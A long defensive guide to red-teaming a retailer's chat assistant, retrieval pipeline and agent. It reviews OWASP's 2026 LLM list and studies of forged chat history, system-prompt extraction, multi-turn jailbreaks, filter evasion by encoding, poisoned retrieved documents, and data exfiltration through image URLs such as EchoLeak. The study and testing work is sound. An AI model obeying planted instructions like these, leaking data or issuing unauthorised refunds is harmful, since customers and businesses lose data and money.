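| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | A review changes what the assistant does |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | One customer sees another's address |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | The refund function accepts any amount |
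| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | A software library contains malicious code |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Fake conversations enter the training data |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Endless tool calls run up the bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant gives the wrong returns deadline |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | A customer extracts the tool descriptions |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | A search returns another customer's documents |
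| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | The browser loads an image address that the model wrote |

Hidden Context Exposure used to cover only the system prompt. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it now covers all hidden context, and OWASP tells developers to assume that attackers can discover everything in it.

Earlier editions of the list relied on practitioners' judgement. For this edition, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project built classifiers to read the records and found enough detail to assign a category to 6,639 of them, leaving about 14% unsorted.

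The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. OWASP's leaders gave the incident data less weight because one noisy year could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They still wanted the data to be able to move an entry when it differed widely from the vote.

Practitioners' rankings differed most from the incident data on misinformation and prompt injection. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, though it was near the top in the incident data. Prompt injection was their first choice, but it would have been dropped from a list based on incidents alone.

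It isn't obvious how prompt injection stayed first when the vote counted for 75% and the incident data for 25%. If OWASP had averaged ranks, with the lowest score winning, prompt injection would have scored at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11), because it came first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents. Sensitive Information Disclosure, where Invicti reports full agreement between vote and data, would have scored about 2 and taken first place. OWASP may have combined the sizes of the votes instead of the ranks, which would have given more weight to a large winning margin. Or the leaders may have made an allowance for prompt injection, as Invicti suggests by calling OWASP's explanation for the low incident count the main reason the entry kept its place.

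### Why so few incidents involve prompt injection

OWASP attributes the low count to what it calls the "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes it as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further, taking the low count as a sign that the defences work.

Some of this is plausible. If the retailer's refund service refuses late refunds, an attacker can manipulate the assistant completely without causing an incident worth recording. But Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models are learning to detect them, so any successful defence probably lies outside the model. Companies have also fought leaks of sensitive data for decades, yet those incidents are common enough to match the vote. Leaks can happen by accident, which may account for part of the difference, but they still show that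 heavy spending on a risk doesn't necessarily keep recorded incidents rare.

Under-reporting would produce the same low count even without any defence. The retailer's assistant is a private service, so a successful attack on it would probably never be recorded in a database of flaws in published software. The victim might not notice the attack either, since the assistant still answers the question about the kettle while the order details leak through an image. Misinformation is much easier to notice. A customer who gets a wrong answer can complain publicly, and a database of AI harms is a likely place for that complaint to end up.

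Alternatively, the databases may record these attacks under other names. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* examines 295 security advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub, published between January 2025 and January 2026. Most fit established categories of software weakness, especially deserialisation (unsafe loading of stored data) and older kinds of injection. The researchers then labelled 100 of the advisories by hand using OWASP's 2025 list. Prompt injection, supply chain and excessive agency were the three recurring patterns, and they often occurred together.

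So people who looked for prompt injection in incident records found it regularly. The sample is small and covers only open-source software, but it makes mislabelling the best supported of these explanations. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident a single label, they could have labelled a planted review that led to stolen orders as disclosure or excessive agency rather than prompt injection.

Criminals may also use prompt injection less than testers do, because stolen passwords still work. OWASP could narrow down the explanations by letting reviewers record several causes for each of a few hundred of its 6,639 incidents. If prompt injection then rose into the top ten, the original labels had obscured it. Otherwise, the defence effect, under-reporting and a real shortage of attacks would all remain possible.

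### When a ranked list makes a poor test plan

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* mentions that security teams use the list as a checklist for coverage. The list works reasonably well for this at the end of planning, when a tester can see which of the ten entries no test addresses, but it works badly as a schedule.

The planted kettle review shows why. The attack enters through the first risk on the list, does its harm under the second, and gets the data out through the tenth, Improper Output Handling, where Invicti places the automatic loading of outside images. A tester who worked down the list and ran out of time after the sixth entry would never check how the browser treats those images, although restricting them would stop this theft. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth place to tenth while its scope grew. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, attributes the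 fall to other risks on the list being more urgent, not to any improvement in safety.

A rank also averages over many applications. Unbounded Consumption, for example, matters far less to a retailer with a hard spending limit than to one without. Misinformation usually needs no attacker, so a penetration tester may not be the right person to look for it. The retailer's assistant can issue refunds, so the list covers only part of its risk. OWASP has a companion Top 10 for agentic applications.

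The ranking fits poorly with OWASP's own advice to assume that somebody will fool the model and to build the system so that nothing important breaks. Whether anything important breaks depends on the refund service, which falls under Excessive Agency. OWASP ranks that risk third, but for this retailer it should come first.

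## How is a chat interface tested?

A tester has to examine the text typed into the chat window, everything else the browser sends with each message, and everything the browser does with the reply. The retailer's tester can do most of this on a staging copy of the shop, with two customer accounts and some invented orders.

### Normal behaviour first

The tester starts by using the assistant as a customer would. They ask about returns, look up a test order, and request one refund that the rules allow and one that the rules forbid. They note which tools the assistant calls, how it refuses, and whether its replies contain links or images. Without these notes, the tester can later mistake an odd reply for a successful attack.

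In *The AI/LLM Hacking Cheatsheet*, Busra suggests testing the chat by asking how to claim a $10 new-member reward that doesn't exist. The model may answer as if the reward were real. A customer who had misread an advert could get the same answer, so an injection filter wouldn't help. The assistant should get its information about offers only from approved pages.

In *The Promptfather*, rez0 looks for the functions worth attacking before writing any attacks, as Ben Naim does. For the retailer, these functions are the order lookup, refunds and the page that displays replies.

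### Every field that reaches the model

Next, the tester sends one message and reads the request in the browser's developer tools. The request might contain the message, a conversation number, the page address and the earlier conversation. The tester puts a different nonsense word in each field and looks for those words in the assembled prompt. Every field whose word appears there is an input to the model.

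History Fabrication targets the earlier conversation, which is often the weakest field. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins used by more than 10,000 websites. Eight of them, on about 8,000 sites, accepted the history from the visitor's browser without checking whether anyone had altered it. A visitor could rewrite the assistant's past replies and, in seven of the eight, add messages labelled as coming from the system.

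The researchers then tried to make a simulated sales bot write computer code, using 11 commercial models and ten runs per setting. Under a loosely worded system prompt, the attack worked in 10% of runs when sent as a user message and 59% when sent as a forged assistant message. An explicit ban on coding cut those rates to 0% and 15%, so better wording helped but didn't fully compensate for the unchecked chat history.

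The train operator Eurostar had a similar flaw. Hackaday's *Great Trains Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) reports that its chatbot's browser client sent the whole conversation with each request. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* adds that the server properly validated only the most recent messages. After Kaya and colleagues reported the plugin flaw, the most popular plugin moved its history to the server. Another developer kept the flaw because some customers' workflows depend on editing messages, but added a logged warning. An application that can't keep the history on its server can instead sign each message with a secret that the browser never receives.

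The tester should also try to open the first account's conversation from the second account. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* lists unverified conversation and message IDs among the chatbot's flaws. The server has to check who owns a conversation, even if its ID is hard to guess.

### When a leaked system prompt matters

To test for disclosure of hidden context, the tester asks for it directly and then applies a few techniques from the taxonomy. Kaya and colleagues did this on 300 live websites that used the same plugin. Direct requests worked on 1% of them, while forged messages raised the rate to about 55%. In total, 219 chatbots revealed their system prompts, but 76% of those prompts were minor, non-sensitive variations on published templates, so most of the leaks gave an attacker almost no information.

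OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* holds that a system prompt should be treated neither as a secret nor as a security control. Under the broader 2026 category, SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* rates exposure anywhere from informational to critical, depending on what the context contains and what relies on its secrecy. The tester can settle this by going through the leaked text and asking what each line lets a stranger do:

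- **Credentials.** A working password or API key is serious at once, because the attacker can use it without the chatbot. The developer should replace the key and keep the new one in the service that needs it.
- **Tool descriptions.** Names and parameters give an attacker targets but no access. They matter if the refund service trusts whatever the model sends. The developer should expose only the tools each task needs, and enforce permissions in the service.
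- **Business rules.** OWASP gives the example of a bank's prompt that states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Reading the limit is harmless if the payment system enforces it. If only the prompt enforces it, the missing limit is the real finding, and it would be there even if nobody had seen the prompt.

Hiding the prompt better is a poor substitute for these fixes. Atkinson's slides, *Hacking LLM Applications*, describe a method that reconstructs an approximate system prompt from ordinary replies, without a jailbreak that a filter could catch. They also treat a good prompt as intellectual property, so a company whose product is mostly its prompt could suffer a commercial loss from a leak that contains no secrets, while the retailer, which sells kettles, has less to lose.

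A model can also generate a plausible but false prompt. Kaya and colleagues had no original prompts to compare with the replies, so they judged the replies by their style. The retailer's tester can do better by putting a random string in the staging prompt and checking whether it appears in the reply.

Models differ a lot in how well they keep secrets, and an overall security score can hide this. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested three models as attackers and defenders of agents in 945 multi-turn contests. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall loss rate, 7.9%. But in a larger repeat of the scenario about protecting a secret from the session, it lost 30 of 60 contests, while GPT-5.4 lost 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3.

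How to rate such findings is disputed. In *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, a developer of the testing tool Promptfoo objects that the Eurostar testers never demonstrated access to another customer's data or an unauthorised action. That seems right about the flaws' severity at the time of the test, but they were still worth fixing because chatbots gain tools quickly. Kaya and colleagues found 144 chatbots with active tools about two months after one plugin introduced tools.

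### One message, then several

The tester now tries to get the forbidden refund, first in a single message and then over several, and checks the payment record after each attempt.

Crescendo, published in 2024, helped establish gradual escalation as an attack. *M2S* (2025) cites work from that period in which people succeeded more than 70% of the time in multi-turn conversations, while automated single prompts stayed in single digits against strong defences. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiple turns, because the multi-turn attacks were also run by skilled humans rather than scripts.

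Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, tested the same 15 closed models both ways. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, they used roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks across more than 1,400 conversations. Enterprise DNA and DIGIT report these success rates:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
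|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude models | 2.19–3.64% | 11.16–16.20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the ranking is probably out of date. The mismatch between the single-turn and multi-turn columns is more useful. A retailer choosing by single-turn scores would have rejected Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. The tester should also use the configuration that customers will get. According to longform.social, Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% when Cisco turned its reasoning on.

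The multi-turn column is based on less data than the single-turn one, with roughly 95 conversations per model against 2,000 prompts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) also points out that one attack method may beat another merely because it has a larger search budget. An attacker who gets five tries will usually do better than one who gets a single try, even if the conversation itself adds nothing.

*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark in which attackers try to make an agent authorise payments, suggests that the advantage of multi-turn attacks can come mostly from one technique. Forged receipts in structured data succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. They accounted for 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes across the seven categories compared. False claims of authority succeeded in 5 of 18,885 single-turn attempts and 13 of 17,666 multi-turn attempts, and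 emotional manipulation never worked in either setting. The retailer's tester should therefore report results by technique and be sure to try a fake refund approval. The refund service can block this attack by checking its own records for the approval.

Longer conversations can help the defender. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical safety, used GPT-4o-mini to attack two models over four turns. The attacker's success rate reached 78.8% against GPT-4.1-mini, but fell from 31.8% to 4.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Claude increasingly pointed out the manipulation in its replies. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the attacker, the success rate on the fourth turn was 33.7%, even though the attacker was by then refusing to attack in about half the conversations.

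A low score may only mean that the attacker was weak. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) found that multi-turn attackers that had not been trained against frontier models succeeded at most 19.5% of the time. Its own attacker, after training against those models, averaged 59.6% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A tester without a trained attacker should at least revise each attempt based on the assistant's last refusal instead of replaying a fixed script.

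Scripts are still useful for screening. The tool in SpecterOps' *This One Weird Trick* (2025) sends five escalating prompts and uses keywords to sort the replies into refusals, near misses and compliance. A keyword match can't show that money moved. Many of these studies measured forbidden text rather than refunds, so their percentages don't predict how often the retailer would lose money. If an attack does produce a payment, the limit in the refund service is at fault. A filter that reads the whole conversation is only a second line of defence.

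### Testing the filters

A filter can fail by letting an attack through or by blocking a customer's legitimate message. The tester therefore pairs each hostile message with a harmless one in similar words, such as "Ignore my last message, I've found the receipt."

To test the input filter, the tester retries the blocked messages with disguises from the taxonomy. Fehrman's *Getting Started with AI Hacking Part 2* also lists misspellings and lookalike letters from another alphabet, which a model reads easily but a keyword filter misses. The tester should check the filter in the languages the shop's customers speak.

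In *MultiBreak* (2026), prompts that seemed benign on their own became effective attacks as part of a dialogue, so the tester should also try the filter on whole conversations.

To test the output filter, the tester puts a fake card number on the test account and asks the assistant for it. If the filter blocks the reply, the tester asks for the number in an encoded form, which a filter looking for sixteen digits would miss. If the number gets through, the filter has failed, but the retailer should also question whether the assistant needs access to card numbers, because removing that access is more reliable than filtering.

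Blocking a reply in the chat window may not stop it from leaking data. PromptArmor describes an identity-checking application that refused to display a reply containing a malicious image. When someone opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer loaded the image and sent the customer's personal and financial data to the attacker.

### What the browser does with the reply

Models often write Markdown, a simple notation for formatting, links and images, which the chat page converts into HTML. If the page also accepts any HTML the model writes, anyone who can influence the model's output can change the page. The tester can check this harmlessly by getting the assistant to write a word inside HTML bold tags. If the word appears in bold, the page is interpreting the tags, and the tester can then try a script that changes one visible word.

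The Eurostar finding was limited to a script in the tester's own chat, which harms nobody else. In Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned*, a red team found a much more serious case of the same kind of flaw at a client. Scripts on the page could read the session cookie, which keeps a user logged in. Conversations also had predictable addresses, and the server never checked who was opening them. An attacker could plant a script in their own conversation and send its address to an administrator, whose browser would run the script and send the attacker the cookie. The attacker could then use the cookie to take over the platform.

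The first control is output encoding, which makes the browser display code as text. A content security policy, which lists what the page may run or load, is a useful second barrier. An ownership check on conversations would have stopped this delivery route, and making the cookie unreadable by scripts would have protected it from theft. These are standard web defences. Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, reports that a single 400-character prompt made Lenovo's assistant Lena leak staff session cookies in a similar way, so a strong result against multi-turn attacks would have given little assurance.

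Links and images can carry data out without a script, as in the planted kettle review. A user has to click a link, but an image usually loads by itself. PromptArmor showed this in HuggingFace's chat interface, where instructions planted in a web page sent out figures from a user's uploaded financial document.

GitHub's fix for Copilot Chat was to disable images from untrusted domains (Willison, 2024). The list of trusted domains needs testing too. In a January 2026 case, the email application Superhuman's policy allowed images from docs.google.com, and Willison notes that Google Forms on that domain stores data sent in a web address. The tester should look for similar features on every allowed domain. A restriction on images doesn't cover links, so the page should also remove links to unapproved sites.

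The tester repeats these checks wherever a reply appears, including emailed transcripts, staff consoles and logs. Invicti notes that OWASP's 2026 entry on output handling now covers text terminals.

For the retailer, the finished plan might look like this:

| Test | Expected safe behaviour | Evidence to record | Control at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter an earlier message in the request | The server rejects or ignores the change | Both requests and the assembled prompt | Server-side history or message signing |
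| Open another account's conversation | The server refuses | Both accounts, the request and the response | Ownership check |
| Ask for hidden context | No credentials, and no rules that only the prompt enforces | The leaked text and what each line allows | Secret storage, or enforcement in the service |
| Seek a forbidden refund in one message, then several | No payment | Full transcript, tool calls and payment record | Refund service limits |
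| Disguise a blocked message | The filter blocks it and passes its harmless twin | Both messages and the filter's decisions | Input filter |
| Request a fake card number in encoded form | The number doesn't appear in any form | The reply and the filter log | Data access, then output filter |
| Put HTML in a reply | The page displays it as text | The raw reply and a screenshot | Output encoding |
| Put an outside image or link in a reply | The browser loads no image and the page removes the link | Browser and test-server logs | Restrictions on image and link addresses |

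## How is a retrieval pipeline tested?

The planted kettle review reaches the prompt through the document store, so tests of the chat window don't cover it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that one such document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. To check for this, the tester follows a document from the form where one person submits it to the answer that another person reads.

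### From the review form to the answer

When a customer posts a review, the application extracts the text and splits long text into passages called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a vector database stores the embedding with the chunk's text and labels such as the author and product. When a customer later asks a question, the search compares the question's embedding with the stored ones.

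| Stage | Test |
|---|---|
| Ingestion | Submit a document from each kind of account, and check whether hidden text survives and whether the application records the author |
| Splitting | Put a marker at the start, middle and end of a long document, and check that every chunk keeps its labels |
| Embedding | Ask the same question in several wordings and see whether the marked chunk still ranks highly |
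| Storage | Try to read and write to the database without going through the application |
| Search | From a second account, ask for text that only the first account may read |
| Insertion into the prompt | Inspect the assembled prompt, and check that any filter runs before the model does |
| Answer | Look for the marker in the reply and in any tool calls |

Planted text can persist across questions and sessions, according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The tester should therefore delete the document after the test and confirm that its chunks are gone too.

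Most of these tests need logs. Ajayi includes search queries and retrieved chunks in the evidence for a finding. Without these records, a tester who doesn't see the marker in the answer can't tell whether the search missed the review or the model ignored it.

### Three different failures

The retailer could fix one of the following three retrieval failures and still have the other two, although checklists often put all such failures under one heading.

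The assistant obeys an instruction planted in a review and looks up an order. The main control is to limit what the assistant can do after it reads text from an outsider, using checks in the order and refund services.

**The assistant repeats a planted falsehood.** Someone posts a review falsely claiming that the shop accepts returns for a year, and the assistant repeats this to other customers. The review contains no instruction for a filter to detect, and the assistant makes no tool call that could be blocked, so the retailer has to control the sources, for example by answering questions about returns only from staff articles. *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a talk on NVIDIA's experience of testing such systems, also recommends linking answers to their source documents.

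**A user receives text they aren't allowed to read.** This can happen without an attacker planting anything. If the index includes a staff article on when to waive the thirty-day limit, a customer who asks about late refunds may be shown it. The safeguard is a permission check in the search. That check wouldn't stop the false returns policy planted in a review, because every customer is allowed to read reviews.

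### Retrieval and influence

A planted document works only if the search returns it for the victim's question and the model then changes its answer because of it. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack designed to meet both conditions. With five planted texts per target question among 2,681,468 clean ones, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that the system in such experiments retrieved only five texts, so the attacker's texts could fill the whole context. In that case, the experiment tests what a model does when nothing contradicts the attacker. Korn instead planted one text per question in a store of similar size and usually retrieved ten passages. Korn tested four designs, all using GPT-5-mini, on 921 questions. Some planted texts were plain false passages, and others were optimised to rank highly and make the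 correct answer look outdated.

| Design | Search returned the plain text | Plain text succeeded once returned | Plain text succeeded overall | Optimised text succeeded overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pipeline | 61.5% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 61.5% | 17.1% | 11.4% | 45.9% |
| Debate between models, one per passage | 61.5% | 53.2% | 34.2% | 51.9% |
| Recursive model with about 2,600 passages | 94.5% | 18.9% | 18.7% | 27.0% |

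For the standard pipeline, 61.5% × 52.1% gives 32.0%, slightly below the measured 32.8%. The difference probably comes from questions where the model gave the attacker's answer without seeing the planted text, so it is worth running the same questions on a clean store.

The search returned the optimised texts almost every time, but Korn attributes most of their advantage in three of the four designs to persuasive wording rather than better retrieval. The recursive design did best, but the planted text there also had to compete with far more genuine passages. The debate design failed to answer 41.4% of questions even without an attack, possibly because of how Korn rebuilt it.

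Planted instructions can be much harder to retrieve. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added an instruction to each of 11 public document collections, and the search never returned it among the top five results for a natural question. When they added a short optimised prefix to the instruction, the search returned it almost every time in most collections. Computing the prefix cost as little as $0.21 per question.

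These results are compatible because Korn's false passages were about the subject of the question, while the bare instruction was unrelated to it. A kettle review is already about kettles, so the retailer's case is closer to Korn's. A tester who posts only a bare instruction may conclude that the store is safe when an attacker who also mentions the kettle would succeed.

Chang and colleagues also found collections harder to attack when they held many passages close to the question. This suggests that a new kettle with no reviews is an easier target than a bestseller. The attacker probably also needs a good guess at which embedding model the pipeline uses, because a prefix optimised for one small open model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's.

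Test results also depend on details of the pipeline. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, showed that splitting documents into chunks can break up a planted text, and that slightly rewording the question can halve an attack's effectiveness. They warn that testing with older attacks may give practitioners a false sense of security. Their attack, trained to survive both changes, was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier ones at changing factual answers.

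Combining keyword search with embeddings helps against some attacks. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), this reduced the success rate of one class of optimised attack from 38% to zero across 50 attempts, but attackers who targeted both kinds of search still succeeded 20–44% of the time. None of the attacks worked on a second collection, taken from Wikipedia, even without the combined search. Because results can differ this much between collections, the retailer needs to test its own document store.

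### A marker in a test review

The tester first finds out who can write to the data store. For the reviews, this means checking whether the shop requires a purchase before accepting a review, whether anyone reads reviews before the application indexes them, and whether a customer can change a review after approval.

On the staging copy, the tester then posts a review that discusses the kettle and contains an instruction for the assistant to include a nonsense word in its answer. From a second account, the tester asks 40 questions that customers might ask, five times each, for 200 runs. Suppose the search returns the review for 24 of the 40 questions, which puts it in the prompt in 120 runs, and the word appears in 30 of those answers.

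- **Retrieval rate:** 24 ÷ 40 = 60%
- **Influence rate once retrieved:** 30 ÷ 120 = 25%
- **Overall rate:** 0.60 × 0.25 = 15%, or 30 of the 200 runs

If 2,000 customers ask about the kettle each month and their questions resemble those in the test, the review would affect about 300 answers. But an attacker can keep rewriting the review until the search finds it, or post several, so it is safer to assume a retrieval rate of 100%, which raises the overall rate to 25%.

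The separate rates also help the tester compare fixes. Excluding reviews from searches about returns reduces their retrieval rate to zero for those questions. Labelling reviews as untrusted in the prompt can only reduce the influence rate, and the tester has to measure by how much.

The tester repeats the exercise with a harmless false claim, such as an invented colour for the kettle, because a model that ignores instructions in reviews may still treat their claims as true. Each version needs a negative control. The nonsense word should never appear in the control, but the invented colour might, since models sometimes make things up.

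### Filters for poisoned documents

The retailer could buy or build a filter that screens each retrieved chunk before it reaches the model. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) show in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that impressive test results for such filters can depend on how researchers wrote the planted texts. PoisonedRAG's code starts every planted text with the exact target question. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only that question, the search still returned 93% of the texts, but the share that RAGuard, a published filter, missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

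They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted texts that contained the target question, and 12 gave no false-positive rate for the filter as deployed. For the retailer, a false positive is an honest review that the filter keeps from reaching the assistant. A detection rate means little without a false-positive rate, because a filter that blocked every review would catch every attack.

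Refusals can distort the results in a similar way. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that researchers usually count a refusal as a failed attack, so a defence can score well by refusing most questions. None of the papers it reviews reports how often that happened.

A defence can even cause the system to give the attacker's answer when it otherwise would not have. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found such cases by running the same questions on clean and poisoned stores, with and without the defence. The retailer's tester can run the 40 questions under all four conditions and count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

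### Who may read what

"People are terrible at setting and maintaining permissions", Harang observes, and retrieval systems are very good at search. A salary spreadsheet may have been open to the whole company for years without anyone noticing, until an employee asks the assistant about pay. Harang suggests using the assistant to look for such files.

*Securing the Agent* (2026) offers a more systematic test. It uses three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents, and their subjects partly overlap. Without that overlap, a search might never return another tenant's documents, even if the system had no permission check. The test runs 300 permitted queries and 300 probes in which one tenant's user asks for another's documents. The cross-tenant leakage rate is the share of probes that return at least one unauthorised chunk. The permitted queries would expose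 a system that prevents leaks by returning nothing.

If the retailer indexes support tickets, the tester can create two customers with nearly identical complaints about a kettle and put a different random string in each ticket. Neither customer should receive the other's string.

Checking permissions late in the pipeline is much riskier than checking early, according to the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026). It cites an experiment by Budigi and Sirigiri in which row-level security, where the database withholds records that a user isn't allowed to see, reduced leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, so a better reason to check early is that the model can't reveal text that the database never returns. The database still relies on correct labels, and the survey reports that leakage returns when they are wrong, so the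 tester should check a sample of the labels by hand.

A late check can also leak information through its refusals. Harang describes a filter that blocked any mention of a secret project. Users could confirm the project's name because the assistant refused to discuss it but said it had found nothing when given invented names. The tester can compare the replies to a real name and an invented one.

The permission check has to cover everyone who will see the text, not just the person who asks. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers an assistant that helps a user reply to emails. The user may be allowed to read a file that the recipient isn't allowed to see.

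A permitted user may also try to copy the whole document store. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the amount leaked was roughly how much of the store the questions reached multiplied by how often the model repeated what it retrieved. With 200 queries against a collection of company emails, one attack extracted 88.3% of the theoretical maximum when the pipeline used Gemini 3 Flash and 6.8% when it used DeepSeek-V3. Models that followed instructions better tended to leak more, so the tester should repeat this test after a model upgrade. The test matters for a company that sells access to its documents, but not for the retailer, which can ignore copied reviews.

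### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. Copilot searches a company's email, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the employee didn't have to click anything. Asking Copilot an ordinary work question later could be enough to trigger the theft.

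The email got past Microsoft's injection filter. It covered many workplace topics, so its chunks matched many questions. Once Copilot had retrieved it alongside internal material, the model followed the email's instructions and put sensitive data into an image URL. Microsoft's link filter did not catch the URL, and the browser loaded the image through an approved Microsoft domain that forwarded the request to the attacker.

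Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, match the steps to OWASP's 2023 list and to NIST's security controls. Matching them to newer documents gives a tester something more practical:

| Link in the chain | Item that covers it | What the test must include |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email enters the searchable store | Harang's advice to limit searches to trusted sources | A list of everyone who can write to the store |
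| The injection filter passes the email | Indirect prompt injection, AITG-APP-02 in OWASP's Testing Guide | Varied wording as well as known attack phrases |
| Many questions retrieve it | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in OWASP's 2026 list | Long documents and questions on many subjects |
| The model applies its instructions to internal data | Sensitive Information Disclosure in the same list | A fake secret in an internal document |
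| The browser sends the data out | Improper Output Handling in the same list | Every link format and every approved domain |

A hurried tester could have marked several of these items as passed, because Microsoft already had an injection filter, a link filter and a list of approved domains. The items would have caught the flaw only if the tester had tried to defeat each control. Browser restrictions also don't stop data from leaving through the service's own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related attack of this kind, Shadowleak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature.

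Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the scores differ because Microsoft judged that the attack crossed from one security authority into another and slightly affected data integrity, while the database's analysts judged that it did neither. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. According to Ravia, customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

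### Coverage in Arcanum and OWASP

| Failure | Arcanum taxonomy | OWASP Top 10, 2026 | OWASP AI Testing Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeys a planted instruction | Retrieved document as the input, with whatever intent applies | Prompt Injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| The assistant repeats a planted falsehood | Retrieved document as the input, perhaps with Business Integrity as the intent | Data and Model Poisoning, Misinformation | Partly covered by tests for false answers and embeddings |
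| A user receives text that they may not read | Cross-Tenant Data Leakage or Sensitive Data Exfiltration as the intent | Sensitive Information Disclosure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Sensitive data leaks and runtime exfiltration |

The planted falsehood has the weakest coverage. The Testing Guide has an entry on poisoned training sets, but a false review can mislead the assistant without anyone retraining the model.

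Some failures are hard to classify because they involve no attack. Arcanum's taxonomy has no natural place for an outdated returns policy or a filter that discards honest reviews. OWASP's Misinformation entry could include the outdated policy, but none of its ten categories is about discarded reviews. An email reply that reveals a file to the wrong colleague counts as disclosure, but Cross-Tenant Data Leakage doesn't describe it well because both people may belong to the same tenant.

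The retailer's tester can add these cases without waiting for a new edition. For the outdated policy, the tester indexes last year's returns article alongside the current one, asks the assistant how long a customer has to return a kettle, and checks which article it uses.

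## How is an agent tested?

An agent can do harm without writing anything suspicious, so a tester who looks only at its reply can miss a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user sees a tidy summary and misses the deadline.

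In an agent test, a finding is an unauthorised action. To establish one, the tester needs three records: the tool call the model requested, the decision of the service behind the tool, and the state of the data afterwards. For the retailer, these are the refund request, the refund service's log and the payment record. If the assistant requested a forbidden refund and the service refused it, the injection worked, but the control prevented the payment. This is worth reporting but much less serious than a payment. Ajayi has testers separate the damage they observed from damage that might plausibly have followed.

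To keep the test safe, Ajayi recommends inert tools, fake secrets, reversible transactions and dry runs. An inert refund tool that always returns "done" can show what the model will request, but not what the refund service will pay. To test that, the tester needs the real service connected to a payment provider's test system.

Agents also vary more between runs than chatbots do. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a talk on attacking agents by two NVIDIA security specialists, grades agents by how well a developer can predict the path data takes through them. The simplest follow a fixed chain of steps, while the most autonomous can loop back, as the retailer's assistant does, and their possible paths multiply exponentially. In one of the talk's examples, an agent tried to install a malicious software package, got an error, corrected the address without help and tried again, so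 a tester should let a run finish before recording the attack as a failure.

### Tools that somebody else controls

Suppose the retailer connects its assistant to a courier's parcel-tracking tool through MCP, lets it remember customers' preferences, and adds a second agent that arranges returns with the warehouse. The tester works on the staging copy, with a stand-in for the courier's server.

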